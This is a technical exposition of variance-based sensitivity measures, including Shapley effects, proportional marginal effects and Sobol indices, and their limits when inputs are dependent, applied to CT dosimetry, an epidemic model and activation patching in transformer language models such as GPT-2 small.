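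Owen proposed this measure in 2014, defining the value of a set of inputs as the variance the set explains, and worked out the case of independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016) named the measure in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* and extended it to dependent inputs, where they found that first-order and total indices can mislead even when used together. Owen and Prieur then argued for the measure on conceptual grounds. Since 1980, some statisticians have divided the $R^2$ of a linear regression among its predictors by averaging over orders in the same way, a method called LMG after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold.

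Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to one, however the inputs depend on each other. They are never negative because knowing one more input can't make the best prediction worse. They sum to one because, in each order, every input is credited with the increase it adds to the explained share of the variance, and that share rises from zero when no inputs are known to one when all are known, since together they determine $Y$. Neither argument requires the inputs to have a density, so Shapley effects exist even for distributions excluded by the decompositions with density conditions, such as Owen and Prieur's example of two on/off inputs that are never both on.

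With two inputs the formula is short:

$$\mathrm{Sh}_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + S_1^{\text{clos}} - S_2^{\text{clos}}\right).$$

For $Y = X_1 - 0.5X_2$ with a correlation of 0.8 between the inputs, the Shapley effects are 0.8 for $X_1$ and 0.2 for $X_2$, compared with variance-plus-covariance shares of 1.33 and −0.33.

### Adding inputs or removing them

Plischke (2022) pictures each order as a path along the edges of a cube with one dimension per input. At one corner the analyst knows nothing, at the opposite corner everything, and each edge adds one input. The analyst could also walk the path backwards, giving up one input at each step and charging it with the variance that becomes unexplained. After giving up a set $A$, the total charge is

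$$1 - S_{-A}^{\text{clos}} = T_A,$$

which is the total index of $A$. Game theorists call this second game the dual of the first. On any one path, an input's charge on the way back equals its earnings on the way out. Shapley's rule gives every path the same weight, so closed and total indices lead to the same Shapley effects, and one can estimate the effects from either. The equality depends on the equal weights. A rule that favours some orders over others can give different answers for the two games.

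### Credit for an input the function ignores

Return to $Y = X_1$, where the function ignores $X_2$ but the two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$. If $X_1$ comes first, it explains everything and $X_2$ adds nothing. If $X_2$ comes first, it explains $\rho^2$ of the variance and $X_1$ adds the rest. The averages are

$$\mathrm{Sh}_1 = 1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \mathrm{Sh}_2 = \frac{\rho^2}{2}.$$

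At $\rho = 0.8$ the unused input gets 0.32. This has become known as "Shapley's joke".

An unused input can also change the ranking of the inputs that the function uses. Herin and colleagues take $Y = X_1 + X_2$, with independent $X_1$ and $X_2$ of equal variance, and add an unused $X_3$ that correlates with $X_1$. At a correlation of 0.8, the Shapley effects are 0.34 for $X_1$, 0.5 for $X_2$ and 0.16 for $X_3$. The function treats $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same way, but $X_1$ ranks below $X_2$ because it shares credit with $X_3$.

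Whether 0.32 is a mistake depends on what "important" means. Owen (2022) lists three senses in which a variable can be important: it affects the outcome causally, it changes the value of the fitted function, or leaving it out worsens the fit. $X_2$ doesn't matter in the second sense, or in the third as long as $X_1$ stays in the model. The data don't determine whether $X_2$ matters causally. Changing $X_2$ changes $Y$ if $X_2$ causes $X_1$, but not if $X_1$ causes $X_2$. Both cases can produce the same joint distribution, and therefore the same Shapley effect of 0.32.

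Statisticians had met the same problem in regression. Their exclusion property requires a predictor with a coefficient of zero to have an importance of zero. LMG violates this property, but a later method, proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD), satisfies it by giving some orderings of the predictors more weight than others.

### Proportional marginal effects

Herin and colleagues carried PMVD over from linear regression to arbitrary functions. They start from the fact that any weighting of the orders, equal or not, yields non-negative shares that sum to one. Their proportional marginal effect (PME) uses the game of total indices:

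$$\mathrm{PME}_i = \sum_\pi p(\pi)\left[T_{P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}} - T_{P_i(\pi)}\right], \qquad p(\pi) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{T_{C_j(\pi)}},$$

where $P_i(\pi)$ is again the set of inputs before $i$, $C_j(\pi)$ contains the first $j$ inputs of the order, and the weights $p(\pi)$ sum to one. In this game the inputs leave one at a time. An order gets a large weight if the first departures cost little, so the heaviest orders are those in which the most dispensable inputs go first.

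For $Y = X_1$ and $\rho = 0.8$, the total indices are 0.36 for $X_1$, 0 for $X_2$ and 1 for the pair. The order that removes $X_1$ first has a weight proportional to $1/0.36$, or about 2.8. The other order would have a weight of $1/0$, which is undefined. If 0.001 replaces the zero, the second weight is 1,000, which is 99.7% of the total, and this share tends to 100% as the replacement shrinks. Herin and colleagues define the PME at zero by this limit, so all the weight falls on the order that removes $X_2$ first. In that order, removing $X_2$ adds 0 to the total index and then removing $X_1$ adds 1, so the PME is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$.

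They prove that the inputs in the largest set that the function doesn't need always get zero, and that every other input gets a positive share. The proof assumes that no input is an exact function of the others.

For two inputs the whole calculation reduces to $\mathrm{PME}_i = T_i/(T_1+T_2)$, so the inputs share the variance in proportion to what each adds when it comes last. The difference from Shapley's equal sharing shows most clearly in a linear model that Herin and colleagues call unbalanced:

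$$Y = X_1 + \beta X_2 + X_3,$$

where all inputs have variance 1, $X_1$ is independent of the others, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ have correlation $\rho$. With $\beta = 3$, their formulas give the following shares for the correlated pair:

| Correlation | $X_2$, Shapley | $X_3$, Shapley | $X_2$, PME | $X_3$, PME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
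| approaching 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

Both rules give the pair the same total share. As the correlation rises, the two inputs' Shapley effects approach each other, because either input becomes nearly as good a predictor as the other. The PMEs stay in a ratio of 9 to 1, the square of the ratio of the coefficients. With $\beta = 1$, the two rules agree at every correlation.

The PME looks better here for recovering the coefficients, but at high correlations it is sensitive to small errors in the total indices. At $\rho = 0.99$ the total index of $X_2$ is about 0.011 and that of $X_3$ about 0.001. The PME divides 94% of the output's variance according to the ratio of these two numbers, so a small error in either would change the division a great deal. Shapley effects don't have this problem because they average in the large contributions the inputs make when they come early in an ordering.

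### What to learn and what to leave out

Two purposes of sensitivity analysis matter most here. Factor prioritisation means finding the input to learn more about in order to reduce the output's uncertainty most. Factor fixing means finding the inputs that can be held constant without losing anything. Iooss and Prieur point out that both need restating when inputs are correlated, because changing one input's variance then affects the others. They take fixing an input to mean that the others follow their conditional distribution given its value.

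The closed index is the right score for an engineer choosing which input to measure next. In the example $Y = X_1$, it is 0.64 for $X_2$, so $X_2$ might be worth measuring instead if $X_1$ is expensive to measure. The Shapley effect of 0.32 understates the value of that measurement, and the PME of 0 doesn't show it at all. The Shapley effect averages the value of measuring $X_2$ before and after $X_1$ is measured, which suits someone who doesn't know which inputs will already be known when they study a given one.

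A Shapley effect of zero shows that an input can be fixed, but a nonzero effect does not show that the input must be kept. The effect is an average of contributions that cannot be negative, so if it is zero, every contribution is zero, and the input matters neither through interactions nor through its correlations. Iooss and Prieur recommend Shapley effects for factor fixing for this reason. But an engineer who keeps every input with a sizeable effect will keep the unused $X_2$, which the PME removes.

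Herin and colleagues suggest reading Shapley effects and PMEs together, because an input with a positive Shapley effect and a PME of zero carries information about the output only through its correlations. The closed and total indices of $X_2$, 0.64 and 0, already show this, and they are simpler to compute and explain. The reason to use Shapley effects and PMEs is therefore to get a single set of shares that sum to one.

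### Radiation doses and an epidemic

Foucault, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, applied both measures to a program that estimates how much radiation a child's organs absorb during a computed tomography (CT) scan. Epidemiologists use such doses to study cancer risk. The program has eight inputs, and the data were 8,848 records from French university hospitals. Some inputs correlate strongly, such as the start and end of the scanned region, at 0.79. For the brain dose in head scans, the shares were:

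| Input | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|
| Tube current × time | 27.6% | 27.0% |
| Tube voltage | 23.9% | 23.7% |
| End of scanned region | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| Age | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| Start of scanned region | 9.6% | 11.2% |
| Pitch | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Scanner model | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| Gender | −0.2% | 3.7% |

The two rules agree on the three most influential inputs and differ mostly on the less influential ones. As expected, no PME is zero, since all eight inputs enter the dose formula. A true Shapley effect cannot be negative, and Foucault and colleagues attribute the −0.2% to error in their nearest-neighbour estimates.

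In abdominal and pelvic scans, the tube current ranked third by Shapley effect for the dose to the red bone marrow, at 13.8%, but last by PME, at 2.6%. The current has almost no correlation with the other inputs, so dependence probably doesn't explain the difference. Foucault and colleagues attribute it to the current's interactions with voltage and pitch, which the two rules divide differently. Estimation error may also contribute. Only 823 scans were of this type, and the Shapley estimate for the scanner model was −2.6%. Shapley effects can't be negative, so that estimate is off by at least 2.6 percentage points. A small share of variance also doesn't mean the current is harmless to change, because the dose is proportional to it in the formula, so doubling the current doubles the dose.

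Foucault and colleagues also analysed a model of the first COVID-19 wave in France, where the rules disagreed far more. The inputs started out independent and became correlated when the modellers fitted the model to real data. For the total number of reported cases, the probability that an infected person has mild or no symptoms received 32% of the variance by Shapley effect and 88% by PME. The date on which social distancing and lockdown took effect ranked second by Shapley effect, with 13%, and second to last by PME, with less than 0.5%.

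### Interaction, dependence and the lost bounds

Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, use Shapley effects to study what makes an engineered system fail. Besides the credit for unused inputs, they name a second limitation: the effects cannot distinguish interaction from dependence. A pair of models makes this concrete. The first is $Y = X_1$ with the unused $X_2$ at a correlation of 0.8. The second is

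$$Y = 0.6X_1 + 0.8X_1X_2,$$

with independent standard normal inputs.

| Model | Input | Closed index | Total index | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $X_1$ | 1 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 1 |
| | $X_2$ | 0.64 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Second | $X_1$ | 0.36 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| | $X_2$ | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The two models have identical Shapley effects, although $X_2$ is superfluous in the first and, in the second, its interaction with $X_1$ accounts for 64% of the variance. The effects match because the closed and total columns are swapped between the models. This makes each model's game the dual of the other's, and a game and its dual always have the same Shapley values. The PME differs between the two models. In the second, it gives $X_2$ a larger share than Shapley's rule does, so proportional sharing doesn't always widen the gap between strong and weak inputs.

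Shapley effects for single inputs lack information about interactions, so Rabitti and Borgonovo extend them to groups of inputs in *A Shapley–Owen Index for Interaction Quantification*.

Dependence also means that the first-order and total indices, which are easier to compute, no longer always bound the Shapley effect from below and above. Owen showed that these bounds hold in any "totally monotone" game, meaning one in which no interaction term is negative. Correlated inputs can produce negative terms, such as the −0.8 for $X_1 + X_2$. For a linear function of two Gaussian inputs, the Shapley effect still lies between the two indices, though the total index may be the lower one. Iooss and Prieur found that the Shapley effect can fall outside this range when the function includes a simple interaction.

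Their example is again $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, with a correlation between $X_1$ and $X_3$. At a correlation of 0.7 and unit variances, $X_3$ has a first-order index of 0.245, a total index of 0.255 and a Shapley effect of 0.29. The first-order index measures what $X_3$ adds when it comes first in the order, and the total index measures what it adds when it comes last. The Shapley effect is larger because it also counts the orders in which $X_3$ comes second. When $X_3$ comes after $X_2$ but before $X_1$, it completes the product and also helps to predict $X_1$, so it adds 0.745 of the output variance. The Shapley effect of $X_3$ exceeds both indices whenever the correlation is between about 0.65 and 0.77 in absolute value.

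Lamboni (2026), in *Sharp inequalities between variance-based dependent sensitivity indices and Shapley effects*, restores the bounds by changing the indices. For each set of inputs that could precede $X_i$ within its group of dependent inputs, Lamboni replaces $X_i$ with a variable that keeps only the information in $X_i$ that is independent of that set, and rewrites the function in terms of independent variables. What $X_i$ adds after that set is then at least the new variable's first-order index and at most its total index. Averaging these indices over the possible sets gives a main and a total "dependent sensitivity index", and Lamboni proves that the Shapley effect always lies between them. For linear functions of Gaussian inputs without perfect correlations, all three are equal. But the interval can also be wide, and in the example above the bounds for $X_3$ work out to 0.12 and 0.5.

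### What the axioms justify

Advocates of Shapley's rule often appeal to its axioms. For example, Huettner and Sunder (2012) recommend the rule for regression on this basis in *Axiomatic arguments for decomposing goodness of fit according to Shapley and Owen values*. Shapley's theorem shows that once an analyst has assigned a value to every set of inputs and accepted the four axioms, only one division of credit is possible.

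The theorem does not determine which value function to use. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) collects many value functions from the literature, each with its own Shapley values. Two of them give different answers for the model $Y = X_1$ at $X_1 = X_2 = 1$ with a correlation of 0.8. If the value of a set is the conditional expectation of $Y$ given its inputs, then $X_2$ alone has value 0.8, so $X_1$ gets 0.6 of the credit and $X_2$ gets 0.4. If we instead average over missing inputs drawn independently of the known ones, $X_2$ alone has value 0, so $X_1$ gets 1 and $X_2$ gets 0. Both divisions satisfy all four axioms, and they would coincide if the inputs were independent. Shapley values over ablated components use another value function, the network's performance when only some of its components are active.

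A null player, meaning an input that adds nothing to any set, gets no credit. An input missing from the formula is not necessarily a null player, since the unused $X_2$ explains 64% of the variance on its own.

Additivity is the hardest condition to motivate for variances, because the sum of two explained-variance games is not generally the game of the summed functions. For example, if the functions $X_1$ and $-X_1$ each have variance 1, their games sum to a game worth 2, but the functions sum to zero and leave no variance to divide. The PME satisfies the other three conditions: its shares sum to the whole, equivalent inputs get equal shares, and null players get nothing. By Shapley's theorem, it must therefore violate additivity.

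Herin and colleagues describe another way to characterise the two rules, without additivity, based on how removing one input from the game changes another's share. Under Shapley's rule, removing $X_2$ changes the share of $X_1$ by the same amount as removing $X_1$ changes the share of $X_2$. Under the proportional rule, the two shares change by the same factor. Neither requirement is obviously fairer, so preferring one is a choice about how to divide credit.

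Weighting all orders equally is also a choice. Shapley described the value as an assessment "based on either ignorance or disregard of the social organization of the players". That is a reasonable starting point for the inputs of a flood model, which have no natural order. But a network computes its layers in sequence, and a Shapley effect gives that order the same weight as orders that reverse it.

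## What if one component is an exact function of others?

One component's activation in a neural network is often a deterministic function of others, because each component's inputs determine its output with no randomness. In an engineering model, by contrast, correlated inputs can usually still vary when the others are held fixed. For example, the start and end of a CT scan's region have a correlation of 0.79, but neither determines the other.

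Take prompts like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", all of the same length. The last token is always "to", so the token vector at the final position never changes. The last MLP in GPT-2 small therefore receives a constant plus the outputs of the earlier modules at that position, and an analyst who knows those outputs can calculate the MLP's output without observing it. If $X_i = g(X_{-i})$, then

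$$Y = f(X_i, X_{-i}) = f(g(X_{-i}), X_{-i}).$$

Once $X_{-i}$ is known, $Y$ has no variance left, so the total index $T_i$ is zero. The same argument applies to all twelve MLPs, however much the behaviour depends on them. When a flood model's inputs are independent, an engineer can fix any input whose total index is zero at any plausible value. Here a zero index means only that the other components already contain the MLP's information, and ablating the MLP could still destroy the behaviour.

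### An exact copy

The simplest case is a copy. Let $Y = X_1$ and $X_2 = X_1$. Either input alone predicts $Y$ perfectly, so both closed indices are 1. Once either is known, the other adds nothing, so both total indices are 0. The Shapley effects are 1/2 each, because the first input in an ordering explains all the variance of $Y$ and each input comes first in half the orderings. The formulas $Y = X_2$ and $Y = 3X_1 - 2X_2$ would give the same joint distribution of inputs and output, so no score based on that distribution can distinguish the three.

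The PME was designed to give nothing to an input that the function ignores, and for $Y = X_1$ it does so at every correlation short of ±1:

| Correlation | $T_1$ | $T_2$ | Shapley effects | PMEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.68 and 0.32 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 and 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In the last row, the two-input formula $T_1/(T_1+T_2)$ becomes 0/0. Herin and colleagues give an extended formula for this case, which uses the largest sets of inputs that can be removed without losing any explained variance. Here these sets are $X_1$ alone and $X_2$ alone, and the formula is symmetric in them, so each input gets 1/2. Replacing both zeros with the same small number would also give 1/2 each, but using different numbers would give a different split. As the correlation rises, the Shapley effects approach 1/2 smoothly, while the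 PMEs jump to it.

Owen and Prieur consider a more extreme case, $Y = 10^6X_1 + X_2$ with $X_1 = 10^6X_2$. The first term is a trillion times the size of the second, yet the two inputs have equal Shapley effects. They call this "quite reasonable", because $Y$ is a function of $X_1$ alone and equally of $X_2$ alone. They also prove that two inputs linked by a one-to-one map always have equal Shapley effects, because adding either one to any set of other inputs improves the prediction of $Y$ by the same amount. This is sensible for a measure of information, but less helpful to someone who wants to know which of two components writes nearly all of the answer into the residual stream.

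Adding exact copies of one input can also change how the other inputs rank. Suppose $Y = X_1 + X_3$, where the two inputs are independent and have equal variance, so each has a Shapley effect of 1/2. If the analyst adds nine exact copies of $X_1$ to the list of inputs, $X_1$ and its copies get 1/20 each, while $X_3$ still gets 1/2.

### When every activation identifies the prompt

The copy is a small case of something that can happen to a whole network. The margin $Y$ is a function of the prompt $x$, and so is each component's activation, $X_i = a_i(x)$. Suppose that $a_i$ never gives two prompts the same activation. One can then work backwards from the activation to the prompt, and from the prompt to the margin:

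$$Y(x) = Y\big(a_i^{-1}(X_i)\big).$$

The margin is now a function of $X_i$ alone, so the closed index of $X_i$ is 1. If this is true of every component, the other indices follow:

- Every non-empty set of components has a closed index of 1, since adding components can't make the prediction worse.
- Every set except the full one has a total index of 0, because the components outside it already determine the margin.
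- In any ordering, the first component adds 1 and the rest add 0. Each of the $d$ components comes first in a fraction $1/d$ of the orderings, so each has a Shapley effect of $1/d$.

Each of the 24 components of GPT-2 small gets a share of $1/d$, or about 0.042. A component whose output later layers don't use gets the same share as one that produces the answer. The extended PME formula also gives $1/d$. The interaction indices are no more useful, because subtracting the closed indices in the usual way gives −1 for every pair, +1 for every triple, and so on with alternating signs.

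The generalised Hoeffding decomposition doesn't help either. The first assumption of Il Idrissi and colleagues, non-perfect functional dependence, fails because groups with no components in common still determine exactly the same events. Their framework's requirement that adding an input to a set always adds information also fails. Their second assumption holds, but only because it excludes whatever two groups can both compute, which here is everything. An analyst who checked only this assumption would find a network's activations as well behaved as independent inputs.

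Herin and colleagues likewise rule out exact links in their definition of an exogenous input, meaning one that the function does not need. The condition matters even when only one input is a function of the other. Let $X_1$ be standard normal, $X_2 = X_1^2$ and $Y = X_1 + X_2$, as if a later component squared an earlier one's activation and both wrote to the residual stream. The variance of $Y$ is 3, and $X_2$ contributes 2 of it. $X_1$ determines $Y$, so $T_2 = 0$. Knowing $X_2$ leaves only the sign of $X_1$ unknown, so $T_1 = 1/3$. The PMEs are therefore 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but deleting $X_2$ because its PME is 0 would remove two thirds of the output's variance. The Shapley effects are 2/3 for $X_1$ and 1/3 for $X_2$.

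### Do real activations identify the prompt?

In the residual stream, one component is almost certainly an exact function of others. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that a standard transformer language model gives any two different prompts different final states at the last token, with probability one over its random initial weights. The difference between the two states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It is not zero everywhere, because at least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts. The paper also shows that gradient descent cannot move the weights into that set.

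Their experiments are consistent with the proof. Among 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs), they found no two with the same last-token state in any layer of any model they tested. They counted a distance below one millionth as a collision, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart.

The theorem concerns the whole stream, which is the sum of the components' outputs, so it does not imply that each output identifies the prompt on its own. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes in a footnote that if a network has discrete inputs and one-to-one nonlinearities, even a single neuron almost always identifies the input. But many nonlinearities are not one-to-one. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every negative input, so a neuron that outputs zero on 90% of prompts does not distinguish those prompts, and its closed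 index can be well below 1. Activations also have finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. A neuron stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, too few to give each of a million prompts its own value, though a head's output vector has more than enough. So when the Shapley effects differ from $1/d$, part of the reason is how finely each component distinguishes prompts, whether or not the network uses those distinctions.

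### Finite prompt sets

With a finite list of prompts, the links don't need to be exact. Suppose an experimenter treats 1,000 prompts as the whole distribution, and a component's activation is different on every one. Each activation value then matches one prompt, so the conditional expectation of $Y$ given that value is $Y$ on that prompt, and the closed index is 1. A column of distinct random numbers would also have a closed index of 1.

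Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, describe this problem for Shapley values that explain a single prediction. They compute each conditional expectation by averaging the model's output over the examples in the data that share the known feature values. If every feature value of an example is unique, knowing any one of them leaves only that example to average over. The first feature in each order therefore receives all the credit, and every feature gets the same score. They tested this on data from 442 diabetes patients, using a linear model that used three of the ten features. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features received identical scores. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) reports the same result for a feature unrelated to the model.

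The usual remedy is smoothing, which averages over examples with similar values instead of identical ones. Sundararajan and Najmi tried windows of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different scores from each, and concluded that it is unclear how much smoothing to do. In engineering problems with continuous inputs, the true closed index is below 1, and the estimate approaches it with more data and narrower windows. But in a network where activations identify prompts, the true value is 1, so a better estimator moves the estimate closer to 1, which is useless as an importance score.

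A head's output could encode the subject of the sentence in its leading digits and a trace of all the other words in the sixth decimal place. The head's closed index would be 1, but a regression fitted to a few thousand prompts would detect only the subject. The regression's score is arguably more interesting. It measures how much of the margin a particular method can predict from the head with a particular amount of data, so it would change with either.

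### How strong are the links between layers?

Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, measured how much of the earlier network is needed to predict an MLP neuron's value. Before its nonlinearity, this value is a weighted sum of everything earlier modules wrote to the residual stream, divided by a normalising factor. They ranked the upstream neurons and attention dimensions (the single entries of an attention module's output before its last matrix) by the variance of their contributions to this sum. They kept the top few per cent and the token vectors, replaced all other contributions with their averages, and compared the result with the neuron's real value.

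In four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B, keeping 5% of the upstream components was enough to predict a neuron's activity with an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen active case scores higher than an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In the middle layers, keeping a random 25% gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. The layers just before the target usually contained a disproportionately large share of the important components.

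For a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small, 5% of the components is still about 2,100, out of more than 42,000. The predictions were also far from exact, and the errors compounded when Knittel and Pfister applied the masks in every layer at once. As they kept fewer components, choosing them separately for each neuron lost its advantage over keeping the most variable ones. The advantage disappeared between 10% and 5% in the two smaller GPT-2 models, at around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They also used the normalising factor from the unmodified run, which carries some information about the masked components. The exact link doesn't depend on these numbers, since all the upstream components together determine the neuron. The experiment shows that a neuron can also be largely predictable when an analyst leaves out most of the network.

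### Coarser or noisier activations

Overwriting activations breaks the links by force. There are other ways to get scores that don't collapse, though each changes the question.

One option is to score a summary of each activation, such as whether a neuron is active. The summary has to be coarse, because a single precise number may still identify the prompt. In the exact-copy example, if the analyst records only the signs of $X_1$ and $X_2$, either sign alone explains $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the variance of $Y$, and both together explain no more. The two copies still tie, with Shapley effects of 0.32 each, and the remaining 36% of the variance is not assigned to either. Such a score measures how well a chosen feature of the activation predicts the output, so a different feature could give a different ranking.

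Adding noise has a longer history in research on how information flows through networks. Researchers ran into the same problem when they tried to measure the mutual information between the input and each layer, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this quantity is infinite in a deterministic network with continuous inputs. To avoid this, *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) studied networks with Gaussian noise added to every hidden layer. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes this from noise added only for the measurement, while the network itself runs without it.

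Variance scores also depend on whether the noise is in the analyst's readings or inside the network. If $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$ and the analyst reads both through independent noise with standard deviation 0.5, each reading alone explains 80% of the variance of $Y$ and both together explain 89%. The copies still get equal scores. If the noise is instead inside the network, so that $X_2 = X_1 + 0.5Z$ with $Z$ standard normal, and the output is $Y = X_2$, the scores differ. For $X_1$ and $X_2$ respectively, the closed indices are 0.8 and 1, the total indices are 0 and 0.2, and the Shapley effects are 0.4 and 0.6. Doubling the noise changes the Shapley effects to 0.25 and 0.75. The PME gives all the credit to $X_2$ at any noise level above zero, because the output is computed directly from $X_2$.

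Adding noise to the measurements therefore gives a score for how well the output can be predicted from noisy measurements. Adding noise inside the network gives a well-defined score for a different network, which may behave much like the original if the noise is small or was included in training. In both cases, the scores depend on the noise level, which someone has to choose.

### Grouping linked components

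Scoring linked components as a single unit works well for exact duplicates. In the example with nine copies, the group of ten gets the 1/2 that $X_1$ had before it was copied, and $X_3$ no longer looks ten times as important as $X_1$. The score measures what the group explains as a whole.

It is hard to decide how large the groups should be. An attention module is already a group of heads and an MLP is a group of neurons, yet the 24 modules of GPT-2 small still have exact links to one another. Knittel and Pfister's finding that nearby layers matter most might suggest grouping adjacent layers into blocks. These blocks would contain many of the strongest links, but each would still compute its output from the outputs of the blocks below, and a single prompt would still determine all of these outputs.

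### Varying independent causes upstream

A more radical solution is to treat activations as the outputs rather than the inputs, as Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) did in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*. Their inputs were random alterations to an image, such as rotating it, changing its hue or erasing a rectangle, together with the order of the alterations, the image's class, and whether it came from the training or the validation set. They drew all of these independently, so the classical theory holds. They then computed Sobol indices for the activations of three image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. An index gives the share of the variance in a neuron's activation that comes from an input such as rotation.

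The first-order index of the class variable rose towards the output in all three networks, which is consistent with deeper neurons specialising in recognising objects. Some deep neurons were still sensitive to simple changes such as conversion to greyscale. The order of the alterations had low first-order indices but high total indices, so it mattered mostly through interactions with other variables.

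In a second design, each alteration had an on/off switch. An alteration's settings then depend on its switch, which makes the inputs dependent again, so Kharyuk and colleagues turned to Shapley values. This may not have been necessary, because each switch affects only its own alteration's settings. A switch and its settings therefore form a block that is independent of the other blocks, and ordinary Sobol indices for the blocks remain valid.

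They also tested whether activations with high indices influence the network's answers. In AlexNet's final layer, the classes with the highest indices for erasing were screen, television and monitor, which all tend to look like filled rectangles. When they multiplied the activations most sensitive to erasing by 1.5, the network's top five predictions shifted towards the five classes with the highest indices. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.07 when they boosted the most sensitive half of the activations and 0.14 when they boosted only the top tenth. In VGG11, the overlap was less than 0.002. Most other combinations of network and alteration also showed little overlap, so this is weak evidence that an activation's index is generally linked to its influence on the network's answers.

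The same design would work for a language model. An experimenter could draw the names, the place and the object in the John-and-Mary sentences independently and measure how much each affects a given head. This would show what the head responds to, which can differ from what it contributes. For instance, flipping images horizontally produced clear patterns of sensitivity in the classifiers' neurons but lowered AlexNet's accuracy only from 56.3% to 56.2%.

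## When does replacing an activation estimate a Sobol index?

To learn what a component contributes, an experimenter has to change its activation and observe the output. Engineers do the same with a model's inputs. When the inputs are independent, an identity that Jansen published in 1999 converts the resulting changes in output into a total Sobol index.

### Jansen's identity

Draw the inputs $X$ and compute $Y = f(X)$. Then draw a fresh value $X_i'$ for input $i$, keep all the other inputs as they were, and compute $Y' = f(X_i', X_{-i})$. The identity is

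$$T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(Y - Y')^2\right]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}.$$

To prove this, we fix the other inputs $X_{-i}$. Input $i$ is independent of them, so its old and new values are independent draws from the same distribution. $Y$ and $Y'$ are then also independent draws from a common distribution. The mean squared difference between two such draws is twice their variance, which here is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_{-i})$. Averaging over $X_{-i}$ and dividing by $2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the total index, by definition.

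In the earlier example $Y = X_1 + X_2X_3$, redrawing $X_2$ changes the output by $(X_2' - X_2)X_3$. The mean square of this change is 2. Half of that, divided by the output variance of 2, is 1/2, which matches the total index of $X_2$ found before.

*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (Goda, 2020) gives this identity and one for the closed index. The closed index of a set $u$ is the covariance of two outputs divided by the output variance, where the second output is computed by keeping the inputs in $u$ and redrawing all the others. Engineers call both designs pick-freeze because they freeze some inputs and pick new values for the rest.

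Activation patching has the same form, with the donor prompt supplying the new value. Jansen's formula is then the average squared change in the margin over many pairs of prompts, divided by twice the variance of the margin. Guo and colleagues score the layers of GPT-2 small this way, with donors chosen to resemble the base prompt. The change must be squared because, with independent inputs and random donors, $Y$ and $Y'$ have the same distribution, so the average signed change is zero for every component, however important.

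But the proof assumes that the component is independent of the others, that the others stay fixed, and that the new value is a random draw. Patching may violate any of these assumptions.

### An index of 5

Suppose two components nearly cancel. Let $Y = X_1 - X_2$, where both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The variance of $Y$ is $2 - 1.8 = 0.2$. If the experimenter replaces $X_1$ with a value from a random donor and keeps $X_2$, the output changes by $X_1' - X_1$, which has a mean square of 2. Jansen's formula gives

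$$\frac{2}{2 \times 0.2} = 5.$$

A share of variance can't be 5. The ratio is this large because the base run comes from the joint distribution, in which the components cancel, while the patched run combines values that don't normally occur together. The numerator therefore ignores the correlation that the denominator includes. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove a version of this for linear regression. Shuffling one feature's values across a dataset raises the squared error by an amount that depends only on the feature's coefficient and spread, not on its correlations with other features.

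The identity still holds for correlated inputs if the new value comes from the conditional distribution of $X_1$ given $X_2$. Given $X_2$, the old and new values are again independent draws from the same distribution, so the rest of the proof still applies. In the example, the conditional variance is $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$, so the total index is $0.19/0.2 = 0.95$.

*The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks* (Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo, 2022) sets out both versions, using $\tau_i$ for the quantity with conditional redraws and $\tau_i'$ for the one with marginal redraws, which are drawn from the component's own distribution regardless of the others. The table below shows both, divided by the output variance, for three functions at a correlation of 0.9. The last column gives the total index under the product distribution.

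| Output | Redrawn | Marginal redraw | Conditional redraw | Product distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1 - X_2$ | $X_1$ | 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| $X_1 + X_2$ | $X_1$ | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| $X_1$ alone | $X_1$ | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
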